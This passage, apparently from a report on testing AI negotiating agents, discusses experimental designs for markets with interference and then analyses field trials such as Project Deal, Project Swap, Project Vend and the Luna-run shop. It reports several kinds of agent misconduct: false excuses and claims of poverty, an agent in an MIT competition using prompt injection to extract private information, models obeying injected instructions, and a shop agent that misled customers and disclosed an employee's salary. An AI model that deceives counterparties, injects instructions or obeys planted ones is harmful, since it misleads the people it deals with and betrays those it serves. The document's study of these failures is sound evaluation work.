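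Suppose an email from eBay leads one user to win an auction that another user, who didn't get the email, would otherwise have won. Purchases rise by one in the email group and fall by one in the other group. Both changes add to the email's measured effect, although eBay has sold no more than before.

The best direct measurement comes from an Airbnb experiment in which Holtz and colleagues tested a change in guest fees on 2,602,782 listings over six days in March 2019. Treatment listings had higher fees than usual, and control listings had lower ones. Guests often compare several places before booking, so someone who sees both kinds may switch from a high-fee listing to a low-fee one. This lowers the treatment group's bookings and raises the control group's without changing Airbnb's total.

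To find out how much this mattered, the researchers ran two experiments at once. They grouped listings into clusters based on which ones guests had viewed in the same search session. In a randomly chosen quarter of the clusters, they assigned each listing's fee separately. In the rest, they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee, so a guest was less likely to see a mixture of fees.

Higher fees seemed to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when listings were assigned separately, and by 0.277 when they were assigned by cluster. The difference is 19.76 per cent of the larger estimate, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Guests could still look outside a cluster, so Holtz and colleagues treat this difference as a lower limit on the bias. Johari and colleagues cite a figure of almost a third, but it comes from a 2020 draft of the same study, and the published figure replaces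 it.

These numbers can't serve as correction factors for tests of AI agents, because interference depends on what changes and on who competes with whom. Holtz and colleagues also found that only 21.3 per cent of hosts had viewed another listing in their own area during the month before the experiment, and concluded from this that interference came mainly from guests comparing listings. Software agents, however, can watch every competitor constantly. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, agents matched each other's public prices to the penny, so a market of agents may have a source of interference that hardly existed among Airbnb's hosts.

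### Randomising whole markets

The most direct way to estimate the total effect is to treat each market as a single unit. Suppose a company runs separate bicycle marketplaces in 20 towns. It gives the new agent to everyone in ten randomly chosen towns, changes nothing in the other ten, and compares the towns' averages. In the $20 game, both sets of towns average $10, so the test correctly shows no gain. With the misleading bicycle agent, the test shows a loss of €30.

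The towns have to be nearly separate. If 80 per cent of a user's dealings are with people in the same town and the rest are spread over all 20 towns, the model gives an estimate of β + 0.8γ, or $0.40, in the $20 game. The true gain is zero, so this is much closer than $2 but still too high. Testers can use past dealings to draw boundaries that people rarely trade across.

Randomising whole towns gives a less precise estimate than randomising individual users. If each of the 20 towns has 500 users and individual gains have a standard deviation of $4, upgrading a random half of the 10,000 users would give a margin of error of about $0.16. If the towns' averages also differ, with a standard deviation of $1, comparing ten upgraded towns with the other ten gives a margin of roughly $0.90. Recruiting more users in the same towns barely reduces this margin. The company has to choose between a precise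 estimate of the direct effect and a rough estimate of the total effect.

Clustering also reduced precision at Airbnb. Assigning 647,377 listings separately gave an estimate with a standard error of 0.013. The cluster experiment used about three times as many listings, but its standard error was only slightly lower, at 0.012. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020), a simulation built on Airbnb data, found that clustering could cut the bias by up to 62 per cent but substantially increased the variance.

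Testers can recover some precision by comparing towns that were similar before the trial. Holtz and colleagues grouped clusters with similar past bookings and spending, then compared clusters within each group.

Their proof that clustering never makes the bias worse in a linear model assumes that the treatment changes every treated seller's demand in the same direction. A pricing agent might raise some sellers' prices and lower others', and the proof doesn't cover that case.

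### Varying the share of users

Comparing markets where everyone has the new agent with markets where nobody does leaves out the mixtures in between. Real markets may stay mixed for years, because users choose agents from different companies. A two-stage design covers these mixtures by varying saturation, the share of users who receive the new agent. The tester randomly assigns each market a saturation, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, then randomly selects that share of its users. The biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran developed unbiased estimators for such designs in 2008.

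The table shows what a two-stage test of the misleading bicycle agent would find, apart from random error, if users met at random.

| Share of users with the misleading agent | Average gain with it | Average gain with the candid agent | Average gain of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | €60.00 | €60.00 |
| 25% | €67.50 | €50.00 | €54.38 |
| 50% | €55.00 | €40.00 | €47.50 |
| 75% | €42.50 | €30.00 | €39.38 |
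| 100% | €30.00 | – | €30.00 |

Comparing the two kinds of user in the same row gives the direct effect at that saturation. It falls from €17.50 at 25 per cent to €12.50 at 75 per cent, but it is always positive, so each user has a reason to switch to a misleading agent. The column for candid agents shows the spillover: their users lose €10 when a quarter of agents mislead and €30 when three quarters do. The last column shows the effect on users as a whole.

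The table also shows that when a quarter of users have the misleading agent, they earn more than anyone did before it arrived. Once the share passes 40 per cent, even the users who have it earn less than the original €60. Neither an ordinary test nor a comparison of all with none would reveal this pattern. A company that tried the agent on a few early customers could truthfully report that they were better off, although the same customers would lose if the product became popular.

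*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a public-health trial in Honduras, used this design. It randomly assigned villages to different "dosages", or shares of households to receive the intervention, and then selected households within each village. The analysis assumed that households could affect others only in the same village, and that only the share of treated households mattered. It also defined the total effect differently, as the benefit of being treated in an intervention village compared with living in a control village. In the $20 game at 50 per cent saturation, that effect would be $11 − $10 = $1, so anyone comparing studies has to check which definition each one uses.

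The assumption that only the share of users matters may not hold for agents. One agent that handles a third of a town's sales could influence prices more than ten agents that each sell one bicycle. The tester can define saturation as a share of sales rather than of users, or make sure heavy traders are spread evenly across the markets.

Two-stage designs also need more markets. Dividing twenty towns among five saturations leaves only four at each, too few to estimate the spillovers well unless the towns are very similar. With twenty towns, it would be better to use three saturations, since with only two, researchers couldn't tell whether harm grows steadily or suddenly as saturation rises.

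### Switching a market over time

A company with only one market can compare that market with itself at different times. In a switchback experiment, everyone in the market uses the new agent during some periods and the old one during others, in random order. Ride-hailing companies use this method because a new fare rule for some drivers in a city can affect the earnings of all the others. In the $20 game, users average $10 in both kinds of period, so the test again shows no gain.

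The main difficulty is carry-over, where events in one period affect later ones. If the new agent opens a negotiation on Sunday and the old one closes it on Monday, neither is fully responsible for the price. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, deal with this by estimating the effect of running one version long enough for earlier influences to disappear. If carry-over lasts m periods, they count only the periods in which the same version also ran for the previous m periods. They weight each result by the inverse of the probability that the random schedule would assign that version to all m + 1 periods.

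Switching between versions of the agent too often leaves few periods free of the previous version's effects, and switching too rarely leaves few independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues show that the worst-case error is smallest when the tester tosses a fair coin to choose the version about once every m periods, where m is the number of periods for which a version's effects persist after a switch. In this design, the first and last blocks are twice as long as the others.

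The longer the carry-over, therefore, the less a tester can learn in a given time. If bicycle negotiations take up to four days, an eight-week experiment has 12 coin tosses. If the effects faded within an hour, as they can after a temporary fare increase, the same eight weeks would have 1,342. If a damaged reputation took three months to recover, a year would have two tosses, with a 50% chance that both selected the same agent.

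Discarding the data from just after each switch can reduce the error from carry-over. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) studies carry-over that fades exponentially, and finds that the error of a standard switchback can't shrink faster than 1/∛T, where T is the experiment's length. Halving the error would take an experiment at least eight times as long. If the tester discards a fixed "burn-in" period after each switch, the error shrinks at a rate of √(log T / T), which is much faster in a long experiment. Other experiments running at the same time can also distort the result, and *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) separates this error from the error caused by carry-over.

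AI agents can cause carry-over that fare changes don't. An agent with memory may keep the previous version's notes, and counterparties may adapt to the version they dealt with last week. Testers can give each version its own memory, but they can't erase what buyers remember. If the misleading agent sells several faulty bicycles in the first week, buyers may distrust every seller in the second, when the candid agent is running. Results then look bad in both weeks, so the difference between them understates the harm. Switchbacks are therefore better suited to testing how agents handle prices or bookings than to testing whether honesty benefits sellers by improving their reputation.

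### Randomising buyers and sellers separately

Many marketplaces randomise only one side, assigning either buyers or sellers to get a new feature or not. Johari and colleagues modelled a market where customers book listings, and found that the better side to randomise depends on the balance between supply and demand.

When there are many listings and few customers, one customer's booking takes almost nothing away from the others, so randomising customers gives nearly the right answer. Randomising listings doesn't, because each customer chooses between treated and untreated ones. When customers are plentiful and listings are scarce, treated customers take places that others wanted, so randomising customers becomes misleading. Randomising listings works better in this case, because almost every listing will be booked anyway and treated listings can draw few bookings from the rest.

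The Airbnb results suggest the same pattern. Interference made up 28.65 per cent of the listing-level estimate in areas with relatively few searches for each available night and 12.05 per cent in areas with many, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both studies measured the number of bookings, but agents bargain over the price. Even if every bicycle is sure to sell, a seller's agent can use one buyer's offer to push up another's, so interference could distort a test that measures prices even when it wouldn't affect the number of sales.

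For markets between these extremes, Johari and colleagues propose randomising both sides. Bajari, Burdick and colleagues independently developed a more general form of the idea in *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2021). A bicycle marketplace might randomly select half of its buyers and half of its sellers. A seller's agent would volunteer known faults only if both the buyer and the seller had been selected. The next table gives invented results, in sales per 100 enquiries.

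| | Seller not selected | Seller selected |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer not selected** | 20 | 20 |
| **Buyer selected** | 16 | 26 (faults disclosed) |

Three of the four groups had no disclosure, so without spillovers their sales rates should have been the same. But selected buyers made 16 purchases per 100 enquiries to unselected sellers, while other buyers made 20. This suggests that disclosure drew selected buyers away from sellers who didn't offer it. Their rate was 26 with sellers who did, but most of this apparent gain came from switching between sellers. If selected buyers sent equal numbers of enquiries to both kinds of seller, they made 42 purchases per 200 enquiries, against 40 for other buyers.

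The table still doesn't show what would happen if every seller disclosed faults, because buyers would then have no non-disclosing sellers to switch from. To estimate that, the tester needs a further assumption. In a follow-up also titled *Multiple Randomization Designs*, Masoero, Vijaykumar and colleagues (2024) assume that a dealing depends only on its own treatment, the share of that buyer's sellers who are treated and the share of that seller's buyers who are treated. This assumption would fail in a bicycle market if, for example, disclosure to selected buyers lowered the asking price for everyone.

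Two-sided designs work only if the marketplace can switch the treatment on for one dealing and off for another. An instruction to disclose faults without being asked meets this condition, but a public asking price doesn't, since every buyer sees the same one. A new model partly meets it. The marketplace could use the new model with some counterparties and the old one with others, but if the two share a memory, information saved from one model's dealings will affect the other's.

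In the simulations by Johari and colleagues, the estimators that removed more bias also increased variance more. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) adds that more complicated designs can be hard to build and can produce biased results if companies implement them badly. This is why many platforms still randomise only one side.

### Choosing a design for each arrangement

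When each user has a separate agent, the choice of design depends mainly on what the tester is changing. A disclosure instruction suits a two-sided design because it can apply to individual dealings. If the change is a new agent that acts for its user in every negotiation, or that sets public prices, the tester needs to randomise whole markets or use a two-stage design. If the trial is studying reputation, it also has to last long enough for buyers to discover faults and for other people to hear about them.

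When one agent serves several users, the group is the natural unit to randomise. The three flatmates share the agent that books their holiday, so the tester assigns one version to the whole flat. Flats rarely affect each other much, unless many are competing for the same few beach houses. There may also be thousands of flats, so the tester loses much less precision than with 20 towns. The tester should record each flatmate's result as well as the group's average, because an agent could raise the average by neglecting one person.

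Comparing people within a group can mislead. In the chip-trading game, delegating looked harmful when people were compared within groups but helpful when groups were compared with each other. However, comparing within a group is right when the tester randomises the order of the flatmates' messages to see whether the agent favours whoever writes first.

Agents that share a limited resource are the hardest to test by randomising individuals, because every user may affect every other. *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments* (2016) describes the same problem in online advertising, where treated and untreated advertisers inevitably affect one another if they bid in the same auction. A company that supplies booking agents to many tennis clubs should randomise whole clubs or vary the share of treated members between clubs. With a single club, it can use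 a switchback, which randomly assigns the whole club to treatment or control in each period. If members can book up to a week ahead, carry-over between periods lasts at least a week, and a 12-week trial would have about ten random assignments.

Saturation matters especially at the tennis club because the harm may appear suddenly. Suppose the club has 60 court slots a week and each of its 40 members wants one. An ordinary agent reserves one slot, while a hoarding agent holds three until the last minute. With h hoarding agents, the members' agents try to hold 40 + 2h slots, so there are enough for everyone as long as h is at most 10. In a pilot that gave the hoarding agent to four members, those four would have a better choice of times and nobody else would go without a court. If 20 members had it, the agents would try to hold 80 slots when only 60 exist.

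## Field trials with real goods, money and opponents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long trial in December 2025 in which 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents sell their belongings to one another. Each participant had a budget of $100. Afterwards, they received a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. When two agents made a deal, their users had to bring in the item, such as a snowboard or a box of books, and hand it over. Unlike the scripted users in most laboratory negotiations, these people owned the goods and had to accept the result.

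### Four copies of one market

Before trading began, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents traded in Slack, the messaging software the company uses. They took turns in random order, using ordinary language to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Users couldn't step in, and agents couldn't consult them. Anthropic says it doesn't think real services should work this way.

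The company ran four parallel versions of the market with the same people and belongings. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

| Run | Model acting for each user | Could participants watch? | Did users exchange the goods? |
|---|---|---|---|
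| **A** | Opus | Yes | Yes |
| **B** | Opus or Haiku, at random | Yes | No |
| **C** | Opus or Haiku, at random | No | No |
| **D** | Opus | No | No |

The agents in Run A made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants learned that Run A was the real one only after a survey, and they hadn't known that the models differed, which raises a question of consent.

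Run A shows that agents can reach deals that people then carry out, but not how much the model contributed, because everyone had the same one. The randomised comparison of models comes from Runs B and C, in which nobody handed over anything. The instructions in those runs still came from people who expected to trade real goods, so they were more realistic than a researcher's script. But nothing that normally follows an agreement took place, such as a buyer inspecting a bicycle, regretting the purchase or complaining to the seller. Only Run A was fully a framed field experiment, and the comparison of models was closer to a simulation that used real people's wishes and belongings.

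### What the stronger model gained for its users

Participants completed 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.001). This difference is large, given that agents closed 782 deals across the four runs and the average participant took part in 5.7 per run, counting both purchases and sales. The estimate compares each person's results in Runs B and C, so it doesn't depend on who owned the better things. It relies on the people who had a different model in each run. Assigning the model by coin toss in each run would put about half of the 69 participants in this group.

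Opus also got better prices. Forty-four items sold in both mixed runs, once through each model, and Opus sold them for $3.64 more on average. Across all 782 deals, after adjusting for the item and the models on both sides, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each advantage was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The p-values (0.030 and 0.015) imply margins of error of roughly $2.40 and $2.00, so the true advantages could be much smaller or larger.

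Anthropic assigned models to people at random, but not to deals. It warns that Opus may have found better opportunities, such as more eager buyers. If so, these figures overstate its skill at haggling. The user benefits either way, but a tester who wants to reproduce the advantage in a laboratory needs to know which skill to test, because a negotiation between two fixed parties would leave out any skill in choosing whom to deal with.

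The unadjusted prices are less reliable. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. The adjusted analysis would predict a gap of about $2.45 from the difference in the buyer's model. The unadjusted gap may be larger because Haiku buyers bought more expensive things.

### Would everyone gain from an upgrade?

The price advantages are direct effects, and they mostly cancel out, as in the game of dividing $20. If everyone moved from Haiku to Opus, sellers' agents would push prices up by $2.68 and buyers' agents would push them down by $2.45, so the average price would hardly change.

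The additional deals could be a real benefit, because each new deal can create a surplus. But an Opus agent might also close more deals by reaching buyers before a colleague's Haiku agent does. The published totals allow a rough check. If Opus users took no deals from anyone else, replacing Opus with Haiku for half of the 69 participants should reduce a market's total by 69 × ½ × 2.07 ÷ 2, or about 36 deals. (We divide by two because each deal involves two participants.) Given 782 deals in total and 186 in Run A, Run D would need about 241 deals for the two all-Opus markets to average 36 more than the mixed ones.

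Runs A and D had the same people, goods and model, so a difference of 55 deals between them would be surprising. It seems more likely that some of the extra deals came at the expense of Haiku users. Four markets are too few to estimate how many.

Project Deal resembles a small two-stage trial, with two markets at 50 per cent saturation and two at 100 per cent, but none in which everyone has Haiku. After the interviews, running another copy of an agents-only market costs little, so a tester could add ten copies at each saturation and compare the totals directly.

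### Did users notice that they had a weaker agent?

Anthropic reports that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, though the survey supports this only weakly. Others have repeated the claim, including Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* and Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) cites it as a reason to judge agents by objective measures instead of asking users.

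Participants saw their results from all four runs and ranked them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three (p = 0.345). The ranking therefore doesn't establish whether people preferred the Opus results, and the true share who did could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 76 per cent. For statistical significance, at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the same model's result. Even if 70 per cent of all users preferred the results from Opus, the stronger model, a survey of 28 people would fail to reach significance about half the time.

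The satisfaction scores are similarly imprecise. Participants rated deals made by Opus 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of nearly half a point, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small decrease to an increase of 0.7.

The fairness ratings, which averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, may be less conclusive than they look. The scale ran from 1, for a deal unfair to one party, to 7, for a deal unfair to the other. If the two ends stood for the seller and the buyer, complaints from the same user could cancel out in the average. A Haiku user who sold a lamp too cheaply might rate that sale 2, then rate an overpriced purchase 6. These average 4, the rating for a fair deal, even though the user noticed both losses. Testers can avoid this by asking how fair each deal was to the user, or by analysing sales and purchases separately.

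There is a simpler reason to expect that users of weaker agents won't notice. A participant with Haiku lost about $2.50 per deal, or roughly $15 over the week. Participants could at least compare four sets of results before answering the survey, but a customer of a commercial agent sees only one and can't know that another agent would have sold the same lamp for more.

### Does it matter how users instruct their agents?

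Participants gave their agents different instructions. One wanted to seem nice because the buyers were coworkers, while another told the agent to bargain hard and start with low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining. These participants' items were not significantly more likely to sell. The items sold for about $6 more, but their sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher, and the price difference wasn't significant after accounting for this. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less either. Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions.

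The data don't fully support that conclusion. Participants were randomly assigned a model but chose their own instructions, and people who ask for aggression may differ from others in what they sell and how they price it. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Aggressive instructions raised an item's chance of selling by an estimated 5.2 percentage points and Opus raised it by 6.6, but neither estimate is statistically significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid an estimated 56 cents more, with a margin of error of almost $4, so their instructions could have saved them as much as Opus did. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

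### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. They chatted for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then each sent an agent onto a trading floor to exchange the book for something they would enjoy more. Clubic and Realtid both report 201 participants.

Each participant also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare the person's ranking with the agent's. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that participants gave ranked lists to their agents, but Anthropic describes the rankings as a way to score how well the agents represented people. The comparison would mean little if the agents had already seen the rankings.

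The agents' rankings matched their users' on 61 per cent of pairs. Ten books form 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, where guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it still limits how much good trading can achieve. Suppose an agent swaps one book for another that it ranks higher, and the two are a random pair. The user will prefer the new book 61 times in 100 and the old one 39 times, so 100 such swaps produce a net gain of only 22 improvements. The true figure may be better, because agents are probably right more often about books that they rank far apart. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their users, and that the agents traded well with what they knew.

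Project Deal had no separate measure of what people wanted. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had evidently understood his taste, but nobody had told it he had that snowboard. Judged by price alone, the purchase would count as a success if the snowboard was cheap. With a separate ranking of what each user wants, a tester can tell whether a poor result came from the agent misunderstanding the user or bargaining badly.

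The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, keeping the opening chat fixed. Every counterparty was an agent, so the whole market could run again with live replies, which isn't possible when testers replay conversations with people. Reruns average out the luck of who meets whom, but they don't add participants, and nobody received the books traded in them.

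Anthropic found again that the model made more difference than the instructions. According to Clubic, it told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure that everyone left with a book. The agents told only to be ruthless scored 0.02 higher, on a scale that Realtid describes as running from 0 to 1. Agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those on Haiku. Because the experimenters set the instructions this time, the result is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal. But they tested only two instructions, both about whose interests to consider. Instructions to admit faults or lie about them might have a much larger effect.

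The scores also used Claude's ranking of the books rather than the user's, so they measure how well an agent obtained what it thought its user wanted. With only 61 per cent agreement between the two rankings, part of the 0.12 advantage would probably disappear if users scored the results themselves.

The agents with the more cooperative instruction accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless agents. This left their own users worse off, though those users hadn't asked them to look after strangers, but it may have helped someone who would otherwise have got no book. If both kinds of agent traded on the same floor, users with ruthless agents also benefited, and some of their 0.02 advantage came from other agents' restraint. On a floor with only ruthless agents, that advantage would vanish and more people might get no book. A user who couldn't tell beforehand who would be left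 out might reasonably prefer the restrained agent, provided that everyone else had it too.

Realtid reports that the researchers compare agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers must pass a licensing exam and seek the best available price. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their client. A marketplace could run a small version of that test by asking each new user to rank a few items and comparing the agent's ranking with the user's before letting the agent trade.

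### Opponents who try to win

In both trials, the agents on each side were Claude models acting for Anthropic employees. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial. Commercial agents will also face opponents designed to beat them.

A competition at MIT provides evidence about such opponents, though without real goods. Michelle Vaccaro analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents over matters such as job contracts and leases. According to Clubic, one of the most effective agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that led the other agent to reveal private information.

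Realtid also reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better in this research than cold, ruthless ones. That seems to conflict with Project Swap, where ruthlessness helped slightly, but the two experiments may have varied different things. An agent can be friendly in every message and still refuse a worse book, so testers should vary an agent's tone separately from its aims.

Vulnerability to prompt injection differs widely between models. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in simulated consumer negotiations. When the counterparty's message contained a hidden instruction, the models followed it in 5 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Most of these models were small, and Liu turned off or limited their reasoning, so the strongest commercial agents may resist injection better. But the range is wide enough that results from one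 developer's agents can't be generalised to a market where users bring many kinds of agents.

### Honesty and promises

The most striking price difference in Project Deal was for a broken folding bicycle, which the same seller sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. The extra $27 could come from better haggling or from saying less about the faults, and there is no way to tell which from the prices alone.

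The messages show what the seller's agent disclosed. In the exchange that ended at $65, it volunteered that the bicycle was about ten years old and needed "a little TLC". The buyer's agent then mentioned the tyres and the folding latch as problems that the seller had raised, so both sides seem to have known about the faults. A grader would still have to decide whether "a little TLC" fairly described a bicycle that Anthropic itself calls broken.

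The buyer's agent is harder to judge. Its user had asked it to speak like a cowboy down on his luck. In its first post, it said it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle, which revealed its user's budget. Everyone in the trial had the same budget, so this may have done the user little harm. Later, when asking for a lower price, the agent claimed that it didn't have much money. Colleagues would recognise this as a joke, but in a market of strangers it could be a false claim of poverty.

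Another agent was arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog. It apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person online. The two colleagues and the dog met as planned, so the false excuse did no harm. But an agent that invents a reason for a late reply might also invent one for a late payment, and Anthropic cites such inventions as a risk of using a system like this without further safeguards.

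Anthropic's article doesn't report how often agents made false statements, although Run A produced the material to estimate this. Testers could compare the records of what each user told the interviewer and what the agent told the counterparty with the object itself at the handover. If a seller mentioned slipping gears in the interview and the agent left them out of the listing, the agent was responsible for the omission. If the gears slipped at the handover but the seller had never mentioned them, the agent may have repeated what it was told in good faith. Without the interview record, a tester would blame the agent in both cases.

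A count of false statements in Run A would probably have been small. At the 2.6 per cent rate of misconduct toward a counterparty that Pan and colleagues found for agents without a user, 186 deals with two agents each would contain about ten cases. Ten cases would be enough to learn what kinds of false statement occur in practice, but too few to compare two models.

Project Deal gave agents even less opportunity to break promises. A deal was final once the agents agreed to it, Anthropic had promised participants that the exchanges would happen, and everyone met in the same office. Like List's local card dealers, these colleagues would meet their buyers again and were selling goods that someone could check. Honest behaviour there is therefore weak evidence of how honest sales to strangers would be.

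Testers would learn more from deals in which time passes between the promise and the handover. A laboratory-grown ruby in Project Deal shows what they could look for. Haiku asked $40 for it and accepted $35, while Opus asked $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Testers would need to know the order of the messages to tell whether the Opus agent earned the last few dollars by breaking a promise to the first bidder or was running an ordinary auction.

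A count of completed deals can also miss failures toward the agent's own user. In Liu's simulated negotiations, 48 per cent of agreements involved at least one breach of the agent's duties, such as accepting terms that needed the user's approval or revealing the user's limit. Models that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful overall, so the number of deals was a fair guide to which model was better, though not to whether any particular deal was sound. Liu also tested a simple rule-based agent, which obtained 70 per cent of the best possible gain on average when it kept its limit secret. When it stated the limit, it obtained nothing, because the scripted counterparty then offered exactly that amount. Real counterparties are often less ruthless, so this result is closer to a worst case. Liu's main score leaves out lies told to the counterparty, which a test of conduct toward both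 sides would have to include.

Agents in Project Deal couldn't ask their users for approval. NDTV Profit, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is now consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate, including how often an agent should return to its user for guidance and how it should judge the reliability of other AI systems. A repeat of Project Deal could test the first question by letting a random half of users answer their agents' questions and approve deals. The results from Pan and colleagues suggest that those users would get better prices, but that their agents would also give them some false reports about the negotiation. Researchers could record this prediction before the trial.

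### Comparing agents with people

Project Deal had no comparison market in which employees traded for themselves, so its 186 deals can't show that agents increased trade. Employees might have made just as many deals with an office noticeboard, $100 each and a party at which to exchange the goods. In the survey, 46 per cent said they would pay for a similar service. But the participants were volunteers who work for the company that makes the agents, 17 of the 69 didn't finish the survey, and nobody had to pay.

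If an agent sold half of each person's items and the owner sold the rest, the comparison would suffer from interference, because both halves would compete for the same buyers' money. Randomising whole offices avoids this but needs more offices than Project Swap had. With six offices, there are only 20 ways to choose which three get agents. A two-sided test that compares the actual assignment with the alternatives could then not give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10, even if all three offices with agents did better than all three without. Twelve offices, divided six and six, would allow 924 assignments and could give a clear answer if the effect was large.

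Companies that use agents to negotiate with suppliers need a control group for the same reason. If a retailer's agent contacts 500 suppliers and 300 of them agree to an average discount of 3 per cent, some might have agreed to the same discount if a member of staff had emailed them. The retailer could divide 1,000 suppliers at random between the agent and its usual buyers, then compare the average discount across all 500 in each group, counting refusals as zero. If the agent got the same result as before, its average would be 1.8 per cent. If the usual buyers averaged 1.5 per cent, the agent's advantage would be only 0.3 percentage points.

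The comparison should also continue after the contracts are signed. A supplier that lowered its price may deliver late or use cheaper materials, and an agent that got a discount by promising larger orders may have committed the retailer to orders it won't place. A company that sells the agent has a commercial reason to report only the discounts, so the retailer should keep its own records of deliveries, complaints and broken promises.

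## Observing agents already in use

Companies put most agents into use without a field trial. Researchers can still study these agents by interacting with them, comparing markets before and after firms adopted them, sending in test customers or reading records. They usually can't decide who gets which agent, so they often learn what an agent did without learning why or how often.

### A shop's owner and its customers

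In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in a trial called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, but its customers, who were Anthropic employees, wanted low prices.

Customers mostly got their way. The agent gave out discount codes when people pressed for them, and let others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes at a loss. One employee questioned the 25 per cent staff discount, since almost every customer was on the staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also missed profits when nobody was haggling. When a customer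 offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

These are failures of loyalty to the owner. The agent also sometimes misled customers, but the shop gained nothing from it. For a while it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist, and on 1 April it promised to deliver goods in person.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and another agent acting as chief executive. After the chief executive was added, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of a sale, so a tester who counted only discounts would have overstated the improvement. The chief executive refused over 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both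 agents ran on the same model, which may be why the chief executive did so little to restrain the agent running the shop.

The shop began to make money, but Project Vend can't show why, because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools during the same few months. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that made the agent research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and suspects that the chief executive was a hindrance. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals, so discounts might have fallen somewhat even if the agent had stayed the same. Anthropic then took the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom to find new opponents. People there quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

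Anthropic employees and journalists looking for a story are not typical shoppers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines run by agents, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry. The agents' losses there are probably better evidence of how far a determined customer can push an agent than of what it would lose in an ordinary shop.

### A shop's owner and its staff

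In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with an agent called Luna as its manager. Luna, which runs on Claude models, started with $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. It manages human employees, whose wishes can conflict with the owner's.

Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays reporting by the New York Times, describes Luna, an AI agent that was a very lenient manager. Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced it to close. It answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". But it didn't always treat staff well. It posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel and often messaged staff late at night.

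In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) gives a fuller account. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its policies and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs had therefore helped to cause the dismissal it was reporting.

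Lukas Petersson, one of the founders of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. He may be right, but there was no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with. Andon Labs also replayed the decision with seven models, which can show whether another model would have acted differently but not whether a person would have.

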